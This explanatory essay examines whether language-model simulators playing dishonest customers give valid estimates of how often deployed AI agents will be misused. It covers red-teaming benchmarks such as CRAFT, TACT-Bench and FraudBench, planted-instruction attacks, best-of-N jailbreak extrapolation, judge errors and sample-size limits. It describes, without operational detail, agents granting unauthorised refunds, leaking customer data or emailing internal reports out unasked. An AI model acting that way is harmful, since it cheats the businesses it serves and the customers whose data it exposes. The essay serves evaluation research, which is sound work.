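# Whether simulated adversarial users give valid estimates of real-world misuse of deployed AI agents

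## What simulated adversarial users are and what they are used to estimate

A simulated adversarial user is a language model that plays a person trying to get an AI agent to do something harmful or forbidden. An AI agent here means a language model that can use software tools to take actions such as looking up an order, changing an address or moving money. Shops, airlines and banks have begun using such agents to serve customers. Developers and researchers test them by having a simulated user attack an agent many times and measuring the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that succeed under a stated scoring rule.

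These tests are meant to address misuse, which is a user's deliberate attempt to get an agent to do something harmful or forbidden. Misuse can be mundane. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, gives the examples of refunds, rebookings and billing disputes, where a small fraction of users can extract concessions they are not owed and shift the cost to others. A developer would like to know before release how much misuse to expect. Whether the attack success rate is a valid estimate of this depends on what went into the test and what the developer wants to conclude from it.

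Developers also have older ways of attacking their own systems. They can bring in a human red-teamer, a person recruited, paid or invited to attack a system to find its failures, and pay for every hour of attack. They can also send the agent fixed messages, as Zhang did with 100 written attack scripts across ten service domains. A script costs very little to rerun, but it cannot react when the agent asks for an order number. Simulated users are appealing mostly because they can respond to such requests.

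### The test loop

Suppose a shop runs an agent that can look up orders and issue refunds, under a written policy that allows refunds only within 30 days of delivery. A tester writes a scenario in which a customer whose coat arrived 70 days ago wants his money back. The tester gives a language model, called the simulator, a persona (a name, an order number and a manner of speaking), a goal (the refund), the facts it may disclose and usually some guidance on what to do after a refusal. The simulator writes the customer's first message. The agent calls its order-lookup tool, finds the delivery date and replies. The simulator receives the reply, but not the tool calls, and writes the next message. This continues until the refund goes through, the simulated customer gives up or the conversation reaches its length limit. Then a judge, which may be a model, a rule or a person, decides whether the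 attack succeeded. In this example, a rule that checks whether the database now contains a refund for that order is enough.

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a retail agent that has 33 tools and a written policy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol plays the customer, without access to the policy, the agent's instructions or the list of tools. One of the benchmark's 17 families of scenarios concerns where a refund goes. In one conversation, a dishonest customer tries to have a new gift card sent to an outside email address without the approval that the policy requires. In another, an honest customer asks for a refund to a gift card already on his account. The benchmark includes the honest customer because an agent that refused everybody would otherwise get a perfect score.

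What a failure rate measures depends on how the judge defines failure. Hashemi Rad and colleagues record a failure if the agent used a forbidden tool or if the final state of the database differs from the state that the authorised actions would have produced. Many of their simulated dishonest customers ask for the legitimate alternative once they have run out of tactics, so an agent that withholds the forbidden gift card but also refuses the permitted refund has failed. This is a sensible way to measure service under pressure, but the resulting percentage is not the share of attackers who got what they wanted. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition. It counts an attack as successful only when the agent carries out the specific unauthorised action that the attacker wanted, so the agent's other mistakes do not count.

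### Which attacker the test contains

In the refund case the wrongdoer is the user. Security research on agents also studies attacks by a third party, who plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a shared document, while the user is honest. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps separate sets of tasks for these two cases, which it calls the direct and indirect threat models, and the results differ. The highest attack success rate under the direct model was 59.6%, for the agent framework OpenClaw running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro; under the indirect model it was 55.7%, for Google's Agent Development Kit. Three of the frameworks were more susceptible to their own users than to planted instructions, and agents built on Google's Gemini models showed lower rates under direct attack. A test with planted instructions is therefore a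 poor guide to what dishonest customers could achieve, although the two sets of tasks are not fully separate, since some of DTap's direct attacks also include planted material.

Some failures involve no wrongdoer. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for sequences of tool calls in which an agent, while fulfilling a harmless request, does harm that the user neither requested nor authorised, such as emailing an internal report outside the company. Such a failure may cost a firm as much as fraud does, but it is not misuse, so it falls outside the question here, as do planted instructions.

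Studies use the word "adversarial" in different senses. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses it for a simulated user who has a legitimate goal but is hard to serve, and its method expressly excludes malicious requests. Its failure rates therefore measure something different from those of Hashemi Rad and colleagues, whose simulated users are malicious.

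### Test suites with simulated malicious users

Much of this work descends from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent must serve a simulated user, follow a policy and leave the database in the correct state. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) counts 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, whose simulated users have no strategy for getting round the rules. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) uses the term "benevolence bias" for the tendency of standard simulated users to be more cooperative than real ones.

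Nakash and colleagues, at IBM, turned this material into a security test. They kept 20 airline tasks in which the user's request would breach the policy, and made 30 retail tasks by adding a rule that the agent must authenticate the customer before any sensitive action. Their attacker, CRAFT, consists of four models. One reads the full airline or retail policy and picks out the passages relevant to the request, two plan what the customer should claim and leave unsaid, and the last conducts the conversation with the agent.

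*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) applies the idea to a bank. The agent has 17 tools and a library of 698 internal policy documents. The simulated caller has a private goal, such as taking over somebody's account, and a fixed list of what he does and does not know about his victim. He can learn a protected detail only if the agent reveals it. The judge reads the whole call, because a request that is acceptable from a caller who has raised no suspicion may be unacceptable from one who has just failed an identity check. Pai and Xian work for a company, Leanmcp. They ran one trial per task and describe their results as preliminary.

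*HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range, with 132 scenarios in seven domains, including healthcare and finance, and both malicious and benign users. A single model, GPT-4o, plays the user, makes up the tools' responses and scores the outcome. A rerun with Gemini-2.5-flash as user and judge gave similar overall trends. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the agent a real file system, browser and command line inside a sealed environment. It only partly simulates malicious users, although people sometimes cite it as a simulation of them. When the user is malicious, the harmful aim is written into the request, and the characters who hold conversations are colleagues and customers the agent meets while working for someone else.

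| Suite | Attacker | What counts against the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashemi Rad and colleagues | Simulated customer, cannot see the policy | A forbidden tool call, or any end state other than the authorised one | 28% to 48% of attacks, six agents |
| Nakash and colleagues | Simulated customer, planned with the full policy | The specific unauthorised action | Airline 54% to 80%, retail 3% to 32%, five agents attacked by GPT-4o |
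| Pai and Xian | Simulated fraudulent caller | Any unmet requirement in the whole call | 35% to 51% of tasks, four agents |
| Zhou and colleagues | Simulated users, malicious and benign | Any of five kinds of risk, according to a model | 49% to 71% of conversations, twelve models |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Written requests and simulated third parties, malicious and benign | An unsafe act, attempted or completed, according to a model | 49% to 73% of tasks that reached the point of danger, seven models |

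The rows measure different things, and the last two include users with no bad intent, so the last column doesn't show that agents give way about half the time. Even within one row, the figure can depend heavily on the judge. Human annotators classed 72% of about 100 GPT-4o runs in OpenAgentSafety as unsafe, while the model used as judge classed 36% of the same runs as unsafe. People helped write or check the scenarios, but the attacks came from models or from written requests. None of the figures comes from recruited attackers or from customers who really wanted to cheat.

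### Three claims that a test may support

Suppose the simulated customer gets his refund in 30 of 100 attempts. Someone could draw three conclusions from this result, and they require different evidence.

The most modest conclusion a simulation can support is that a failure is possible. One transcript is enough to show this, and it hardly matters whether the simulated customer resembles a real one, since a person could type the same words. But the agent, its tools and its policy must match the ones the shop will deploy, and the judge must be right that the refund broke a rule. The attacker's knowledge also matters. CRAFT works from the complete policy document, so its successes show what a customer who had read that document could do, and some firms do not publish theirs. When Nakash and colleagues removed the component that analyses the policy, CRAFT's success rate against GPT-4o in the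 airline tasks fell from 70.0% to 55.0%. A simulator's failure to obtain the refund does not show that nobody could obtain it.

A developer choosing between two agents needs to know whether agent A is safer than agent B. A simulated customer can be far too persistent or far too meek and still be useful for this, provided that its faults affect both agents alike and real customers would produce the same order. But the order can change with the simulator. In the airline tasks, with GPT-4o playing the customer, a simulated customer without a strategy succeeded against GPT-4o 42.5% of the time, the lowest rate among five agents, and against DeepSeek-V3 52.5% of the time. With CRAFT's planning, the rates were 70.0% and 53.8%, and DeepSeek-V3 became the most resistant of the five. Each rate comes from 20 tasks run four times, so chance may explain some of the change. TACT-Bench shows a smaller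 change in order. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest failure rate both against an attacker without a prescribed strategy and against the suite's own, better-equipped attacker, while DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped from second place to fourth. Replacing the simulator with real people might also change the order.

The most ambitious conclusion is that misuse will occur at a given rate after release. This requires full external validity, meaning that the test result holds for the people and conditions outside the test. The simulated customers would have to want what real cheats want, in the same proportions, with the same skill and patience. None of these suites was built that way. Hashemi Rad and colleagues give each of their 17 scenarios nine versions that differ only in names, accounts and amounts, so a scenario that shops meet daily counts as much as one they never meet. Nakash and colleagues report that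 CRAFT beat GPT-4o in 70.0% of single attempts, and that for 85.0% of the tasks at least one of four attempts succeeded. Which number matters to a firm depends on how often refused customers try again, which the experiment doesn't measure. A test's success rate also has a different denominator from the rate of misuse in a day's trade, because the test consists entirely of attacks.

Authors do not always distinguish these conclusions. Nakash and colleagues write that conventional attack methods "severely underestimate the true risk posed by malicious users". Their experiment shows that a planned attack succeeds where an unplanned one fails, which is valuable evidence of what is possible. But the true risk also depends on how many customers plan attacks as CRAFT does, and they did not study customers.

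### How researchers regard the method

The builders of these suites mostly defend them as stress tests. A developer can rerun the same thousand conversations after every change to the agent, at little cost, and can test situations in which a real failure would be intolerable. Zhou and colleagues give the example of traffic control, which a model can imitate when there is no safe interface to the real system. They also found that conversations of several turns revealed up to three times as many safety risks as single messages taken from older collections of attacks. On this view, it matters little that the simulated customer is unlike the average customer, just as a crash test is unlike the average drive. I think this defense works for the first of the three claims, and it may be good enough for the second if the ranking holds across several different simulators.

 

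The opposing view is that a model is a poor stand-in for a person. *Lost in Simulation*, which studies ordinary customers with ordinary requests, calls simulated users "unreliable proxies for human users" in its full title. Malicious users are harder still to simulate, because the model playing them has been trained to refuse harmful requests. In some runs of TACT-Bench, the simulator refused to play the malicious user, and the researchers had to discard those conversations. On this view, an attack success rate describes an encounter between two models and should not be used in a forecast at all.

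A position between these two holds that simulation becomes usable once it has been calibrated against human data, meaning that rates measured with simulated users agree with rates measured with people. Zhou and colleagues take a small step towards this. Annotators found their simulated users believable in 92% of 100 sampled conversations, but Zhou and colleagues warn against concluding that such users can fully replace real people in red-teaming, and they suggest adding real users and real tools to the framework. Believability is a much weaker property than calibration. A simulated customer may sound just like a real one seeking a refund for a coat, yet argue for twenty turns when the real customer would have given up after two.

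## From attack success in a test to a rate of misuse in deployment

In a shop's ordinary trade most customers want nothing improper, and those who do differ in what they want and in how they try to get it. Elementary probability shows how these facts combine into a forecast. Let *a* be the share of sessions that contain a misuse attempt. Sort the attempts into combinations of a goal and a tactic, such as seeking a late refund by lying about the delivery date. Let *wᵢ* be the share of real attempts that use combination *i*, and *fᵢ* the share of those attempts in which the agent gives way. Then

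misuse rate per session = *a* × Σ *wᵢfᵢ*

The sum is the success rate of real attackers, and multiplying it by *a* gives the number of successes per session. The formula holds whatever attackers are like, as long as each session with an attempt falls under exactly one combination.

A simulated test yields a different quantity:

attack success rate = Σ *vᵢgᵢ*

*vᵢ* is the share of combination *i* in the tester's own mix, and *gᵢ* is the agent's failure rate against the simulated user. The share *a* is missing because the tester decided that every session would contain an attack. The real frequencies *wᵢ* are missing too, so at best the test gives an average of the failure rates with the wrong weights. The failure rates themselves may also be wrong, since a simulated user may lie better or worse than a person. Even if *gᵢ* equals *fᵢ* for every combination, the forecast can still be badly wrong.

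### A worked example

Suppose the shop's agent handles a million sessions, and 500 of them contain a misuse attempt. In 90% of the attempts, the customer asks for a refund he is not owed, and in 10% he asks for another customer's data. The agent complies with 10% of the refund attempts and 60% of the data attempts.

| Goal | Real attempts | Agent gives way | Real successes | Share of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
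| Undeserved refund | 450 | 10% | 45 | 50% |
| Another customer's data | 50 | 60% | 30 | 50% |
| Total | 500 | 15% | 75 | 100% |

Suppose a million sessions include 500 real attacks, 450 aimed at a goal where attacks succeed 10% of the time and 50 at a goal where they succeed 60% of the time. Real attackers then succeed in 75 sessions, or 15% of their attempts. A tester who divides the simulated attacks equally between the two goals finds a success rate of 35% and forecasts 175 successful attacks, more than twice the true number. The error comes entirely from the mix of goals, since the tester measured the success rate for each goal perfectly.

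The equal split also distorts the choice of what to fix first. Data theft accounts for six in seven of the successes in the test but only 30 of the 75 in real use. Halving the agent's failure rate on refunds would prevent about 22 incidents per million sessions, while halving it on data theft would prevent 15. The shop may still want to protect the data first because a leak does more harm than a refund, but the attack success rate doesn't measure severity.

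A comparison between agents can fail in the same way. Suppose a rival agent complies with 20% of refund-seekers and 30% of data-seekers. It looks safer in the test because it fails in 25% of attempts, compared with 35% for the current agent. But with the real mix of customers it fails in 21% of attempts, or 105 sessions, compared with 75 for the current agent.

Published results show how much the mix can matter. In its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives refusal rates for three sets of malicious requests to agents. They are written requests, not conversations with simulated users. Without added safeguards the model refused all of 150 coding requests, 77.8% of runs on 49 prompts for the programming tool Claude Code, and 88.39% of 112 tasks that involved operating a computer. Giving the three sets equal weight puts the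 share of requests not refused at about 11%, and weighting them by the number of requests puts it at about 8%. Neither set of weights reflects how often people ask for such things. The order of two other models changes with the set: Claude Haiku 4.5 refused more of the Claude Code prompts than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, 69.39% against 63.06%, but fewer of the computer tasks, 72.32% against 83.03%. (A model that doesn't refuse may still fail to do the harm, so these figures are not quite attack success rates.)

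When Anthropic added two sets of precautionary instructions, the share of malicious Claude Code runs that Opus 4.5 did not refuse fell from 22.2% to 2.65%. The company applies these instructions in the product, so the lower figure is the relevant one for a forecast.

Uncertainty about *a* can matter more than all of this. Correcting the tester's mix changed the shop's forecast by a factor of 2.3. If the shop doesn't know whether 500 or 5,000 sessions in a million contain an attempt, its forecast varies by a factor of ten, from 75 to 750 incidents, and running more simulated attacks won't narrow that range. The value of *a* can also change over time. Customers who hear that an agent pays out may try more often, so misuse can rise after release even if the agent stays the same.

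### Repeated attempts

A customer whom the agent refuses can open a new chat and try again. If each try has a 5% chance of success and the tries are independent, his chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Retrying leaves the success rate per session at 5%. A customer who stops after the first success, or after ten failures, uses about eight sessions on average, so 500 sessions with attempts might come from about 62 such customers or from 500 people who each try once. The shop loses about 25 refunds either way, but 40% of the persistent customers succeed, compared with 5% of those who try once. Blocking an account after three failed attempts would help only against persistent customers. A forecast therefore has to state whether it counts sessions or people.

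*Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) describes a public contest, run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which recruited attackers got 50 agents to commit 60,000 policy violations. Zou gives the attack success rate as 100%, but also reports one violation in every 25 chats, or 4%. These figures can both be right because only the 4% is a rate per chat.

Assuming that repeated attempts succeed independently usually exaggerates the effect of persistence. CRAFT, the simulated airline customer of Nakash and colleagues, had a 70.0% success rate on a single try. Four independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once in 99% of tasks, but the actual figure was 85.0%. The gap is larger in tests with planted instructions, where the user is honest. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks of this kind succeeded against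 that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Independence would predict 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the later Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Independent tries would have made success practically certain by then.

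The most likely reason is that some goals are much harder than others. Suppose an agent gives way 10% of the time on half of all goals and never on the rest. The average for a single try is 5%, as before, but after ten tries an attacker has succeeded on only 33% of goals, and he can never pass 50%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, build this variation into a formula. They assume that the success chance per try varies across harmful requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. If *S(n)* is the share of requests on which at least one of *n* tries succeeds, then for large *n* and *N*

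1 − *S(N)* ≈ (1 − *S(n)*) × (*n/N*)^α

The share of requests that the agent still resists thus falls as a power of the number of tries. This is much slower than the exponential decline that would occur if tries were independent and every request had the same chance of success. With α at 0.4, an agent that still resists 60% of requests after ten tries will resist about 24% after a hundred. If the success chance were the same for every request, it would resist 0.6%.

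Feng and colleagues tested the method with automated jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries from 100 tries per request, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found that which of two attack methods works better can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes small random changes to the text did worse than ADV-LLM on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

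This may not carry over to a shop, for two reasons. The parameters are fitted to the requests in the test, and Feng and colleagues warn that a different set of requests may change every extrapolation. The method also treats each attempt as independent, but a person can learn from a refusal, and the shop can close their account.

### Reweighting the tester's mix

If the shop knows the real frequencies, it can correct its test without running it again. It multiplies each simulated success by the ratio of real to simulated frequency, *wᵢ/vᵢ*, and divides the total by the number of simulated attacks. Suppose the tester ran 100 attacks for each goal and recorded 10 undeserved refunds and 60 data leaks. Refund attacks make up 90% of real attempts and 50% of the test, so each refund counts as 1.8 successes and each leak as 0.2. The total is 18 + 12 = 30 successes in 200 attacks, or 15%, which is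 the true rate.

Statisticians call this importance sampling, and it lets a tester focus on attacks that are likely to succeed and still get an unbiased average. It works only if the test includes every combination of goal and tactic that succeeds in real use. Suppose that 5% of real attempts use a tactic the simulator never produces, that this tactic succeeds against the agent 80% of the time, and that refund attempts make up 85% of the total instead of 90%. The true success rate is now 18.5%. Reweighting the recorded successes gives 14.5%, or 15.3% if the tester rescales the weights to add up to 1. Reweighting can't account for the missing tactic because its simulated frequency is zero, so the ratio is undefined and there are no recorded successes to weight. The test data don't show that a tactic is missing, so the tester would have to learn of it elsewhere, for instance from a sample of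 attacks by people.

A similar failure appears in a study of rare coding errors that involves no users. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) alters a model so that a rare error becomes common, collects examples and uses them to estimate the original rate. Reweighting was the more accurate of the paper's two estimates for short expressions, where the error takes a single form. For longer pieces of code, the errors took several forms that the altered model did not always reproduce, and reweighting was sometimes far off.

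Tactics that the simulator produces only occasionally cause a milder problem. If a tactic makes up half of real attempts but 1% of simulated ones, each simulated example of it gets a weight of 50. In a test of 200 conversations, about two would then represent half of all real attempts, and a different outcome in one of them could change the estimate by 25 percentage points. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates rare errors by ordinary models, uses the standard remedy of drawing part of the test from the real distribution. If half the test cases come from there, no weight can exceed 2. A developer who has not yet released an agent has no such distribution to draw on, unless an earlier product served similar customers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes the opening of each test conversation from real traffic, so the sample already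 reflects real frequencies.

Reweighting also assumes that the attacks within a category are alike, but they may not be, since small differences in wording can have large effects. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used Grok-3 to reword harmful queries 25 times and found that a rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The category "seeking a refund by lying about the delivery date" may therefore include attacks with very different chances of success. A tester can divide the category more finely, by tone, length or the details of the lie, but must then know how often each subdivision occurs in real use. With enough subdivisions, nobody will have that information, and most subdivisions will contain no simulated attacks.

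### When two attack success rates are comparable

A developer who only wants to know which of two agents is safer doesn't need *a*, and may also hope to do without the real frequencies. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, all at Microsoft, examine when such comparisons are legitimate. Their examples are jailbreaks of chat models, but they expect much of the argument to apply to other tests.

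Chouldechova and colleagues use the statistical distinction between an estimand, the quantity a researcher wants to know, and an estimate, the number a study produces. For an attack success rate, three things define the estimand: the criteria for success, the distribution of attackers' goals, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and can do. It also matters how the researcher turns several tries at one goal into a single success or failure. Two conditions together suffice for a meaningful comparison of two rates: conceptual coherence, which means that the estimands are worth comparing, and measurement validity, which means that each rate is a sound estimate of its estimand.

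Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B model. The researchers who proposed one of them, Generation Exploitation, reported a success rate of 0.89 for it, against 0.31 for GCG, an established attack. But for each harmful request, they sampled eight responses under each of 49 model settings, 392 in all, and selected the one that a scoring model rated most harmful. GCG had only one response per request. If every response had only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of the 392 would be harmful 98% of the time, so the difference between 0.89 and 0.31 doesn't show that the new attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the work and found that success with a single response stayed at about 0.2 under most settings. They also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to the smaller Llama 2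 7B up to 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers highly variable. The success rate reached 0.83, close to the 0.88 that an earlier study reported for the best of 17 jailbreaks, although the two studies used different judges. Comparing a simulated customer who has four chances at a refund with one who has a single chance raises the same problem.

A test can give an invalid estimate even when it is meant to measure the same quantity as the deployment estimate. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included ten about political activities, which its writers intended as breaches of AI companies' usage policies. Chouldechova and colleagues closely read the ten against OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly breach it in one case, clearly not breach it in two, and be borderline in seven. A high success rate on such requests is little evidence about safety.

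The judge is another source of error. If the true success rate is *s*, the judge recognises a share *t* of real successes and wrongly counts a share *e* of failures as successes, the measured rate will on average be

*t* × *s* + *e* × (1 − *s*)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems against which attacks succeed half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured success rate is 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on their answers. Judge errors distort the estimate even more when success is rare. If the true rate is 1%, a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures will produce an estimate of nearly 6%, and most of the successes it counts will actually be failures.

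Researchers often compare success rates between areas of risk, such as crime and adult content, although one area may simply have easier requests. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the comparison reasonable if the tester's mix of requests in each area matches real use of the system. It then shows where the system misbehaves more often under typical use. In the shop's case, comparing refunds with data theft would be justified if the test reproduced the way real customers pursue each.

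### What a test without failures can prove

Suppose a test ends without a single successful attack. The result is reassuring only if an unsafe agent would probably have failed at least once. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, turns this thought into a sample-size formula. Kaur compares two hypotheses about the harm rate in the test, an elevated rate *p* and an acceptable rate *rp*, where *r* is usually one half. If the trials are independent, *n* of them all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ on the worse hypothesis and (1 − *rp*)ⁿ on the better one. A clean test therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the worse hypothesis by

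Λ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]ⁿ

Kaur calls the largest factor by which one result can change the odds, for a given testing budget, the evidential ceiling. To reduce the odds to a fraction τ of what they were, the tester needs

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)] ≈ −ln τ / [*p*(1 − *r*)]

For a tenfold update (τ = 0.1), with a harm rate of 1% and *r* at one half, the exact formula requires 458 prompts. Many existing test sets are that large, and Kaur uses the result to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. The required number of prompts is inversely proportional to the harm rate, as Kaur's figures show.

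| Elevated harm rate | Clean prompts needed for a tenfold update | Chance that 520 prompts all come out clean at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 458 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 4,602 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 46,049 | 94.9% |
| 0.001% | 460,514 | 99.5% |

If the harm rate is 0.01%, a test of 520 prompts will nearly always find no harm. It would find none about as often if the rate were half as high, so the result hardly distinguishes the two rates. Finding no harm in 520 prompts does show, with 95% confidence, that the harm rate on such prompts is below 0.57%, but that limit is 57 times as high as 0.01%.

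What a single failure shows also depends on the rates being compared. If the elevated rate is 1%, we would expect about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is evidence that the agent has the lower rate. If the elevated rate is 0.01%, a failure is unlikely under either hypothesis, and a single one nearly doubles the odds that the agent has the elevated rate.

Even a tenfold update supports only a modest conclusion. Someone who started with even odds would now think a harm rate of 0.5% ten times as likely as a rate of 1%. For the shop with 500 attempts in a million sessions, these rates would mean 2.5 and 5 successful attacks, if the simulated attacks resembled the real ones. Rare failures matter more for a larger operation. With a hundred million sessions and the same share of attempts, an agent that fails once in 10,000 attacks will fail about five times, and the chance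 of at least one failure exceeds 99%.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, try to predict rare failures from small tests. They measure how likely each test query is to produce harm, including queries that have not yet done so, and extrapolate from the most dangerous ones to larger numbers of queries. For their misuse experiments, they had a model write the queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse estimates were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method accounts for a larger number of queries but not a different mix, because it assumes that queries in the test and in use come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt to the model.

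Kaur then extends the argument from fixed prompts to attackers who adapt, which makes it relevant to simulated users. Let *q₁* be the probability that an attack procedure succeeds against an unsafe system, and *q₀* the probability that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. These replace *p* and *rp* in the formula for Λ. If *q₁* is 90% and *q₀* is 10%, one failed attack reduces the odds that the system is unsafe ninefold, and two reduce them 81-fold. If both probabilities are 90%, neither a failed attack nor a successful one changes the odds, because each result is equally likely whether or not the system is safe. With 90% and 85%, five failed attacks reduce the odds less than eightfold. These values are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of any real attacker.

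An attack success rate gives at most *q₁*. CRAFT's successes against GPT-4o, for instance, show that CRAFT is a capable attacker in the airline tasks. A tester would also need *q₀*, the rate at which CRAFT defeats agents that are safe enough to deploy, to interpret its failure against a new agent. Kaur suggests measuring *q₁* on a system known to be vulnerable, but concedes that *q₀* is harder to establish. For a shop, measuring *q₀* would require agreement on what counts as an acceptably safe agent, and few tests begin with such an agent.

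The sample sizes depend on trials being approximately independent, which they often aren't in simulated tests. A twenty-turn conversation with a simulated customer who adapts along the way is one trial. Near-copies of a scenario also provide less information than the same number of independent trials. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the outcomes of the nine near-identical versions of a TACT-Bench scenario, the nine would provide about as much information as two independent conversations.

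Kaur works for a security company, APIsec, which may have a commercial interest in the finding that fixed benchmarks cannot certify rare harms and that skilled attackers can do better. But the derivations are easy to check, and Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary and the harm rates as assumptions. A more serious limit, which Kaur states outright, is that a clean result on one distribution of attacks places no upper bound on the harm rate under another unless some further assumption links the two. Kaur's comparison of benchmark prompts with real chats covers only ordinary traffic, so it cannot supply that link for attackers. If 458 simulated customers fail to get an undeserved refund, the shop still needs separate evidence that real customers behave enough like the simulated ones before it can apply the result to them.

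## How closely simulated users match ordinary users

Nearly all the evidence on how closely simulated customers resemble real ones concerns ordinary users, who have a legitimate request and aren't trying to cheat, because they are far easier to recruit and record than people who are. Matching ordinary users is also a minimum standard for simulating adversarial ones, since a model that can't reproduce an honest customer's behavior is unlikely to reproduce a dishonest customer's.

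Simulated customers can resemble real ones in how they write, in how often the agent succeeds when serving them, or both. A forecast of misuse depends mainly on how closely the agent's success rates match.

### People and models on the same tasks

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison. Its first author also led HAICOSYSTEM, but this is a separate study, and its customers are honest. The researchers used Prolific, an online service for recruiting research participants, to find 451 adults in the United States to play the customer in τ-bench. Three separate groups worked through all 165 airline and retail tasks, and 31 language models played the customer in the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so any difference in its success rate comes from the customer's side.

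Zhou and colleagues combine six scores into a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + Eval + 100 × (1 − ECE)] / 6

The four D scores compare behaviour. D1 covers style, such as length and politeness. D2 covers how much information the customer gives and how early, D3 covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty, and D4 covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan. Each is an average over several features, and the score for one feature is

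100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

where *M* is the simulator's value and *H* the human one. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's turns contained a polite word such as "please", compared with 15.3% of people's turns, which gives a score of about 48 for politeness.

Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent, in a survey after each conversation, agree with people's ratings. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between the agent's success rate with the simulator and its success rate with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, calculate the gap at each level, and average the gaps, weighting each level by its number of tasks. An ECE of 0.10 means an average gap of 10 percentage points.

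| Customer | D1 style | D2 information | D3 clarification | D4 reaction | Eval | ECE | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39.9 | 74.1 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 73.9 | 0.339 | 62.1 |
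| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 0.192 | 46.9 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, at 76.0, while people scored 92.7. The gap was widest in style. Three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns, compared with 29.0% of people's. In a task about returning an air purifier, the human participant typed only a name and postcode when the agent asked for them, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered in full, courteous sentences and finished in three turns.

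More capable models were not reliably better at simulating ordinary users. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Among Anthropic's models, the small Claude 3 Haiku scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's models were the exception, as their fidelity tended to rise with general ability.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching as much as 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" because the simulated customer volunteers everything the agent needs, tolerates its mistakes and rarely gets annoyed. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test these habits separately to find out which of them matters.

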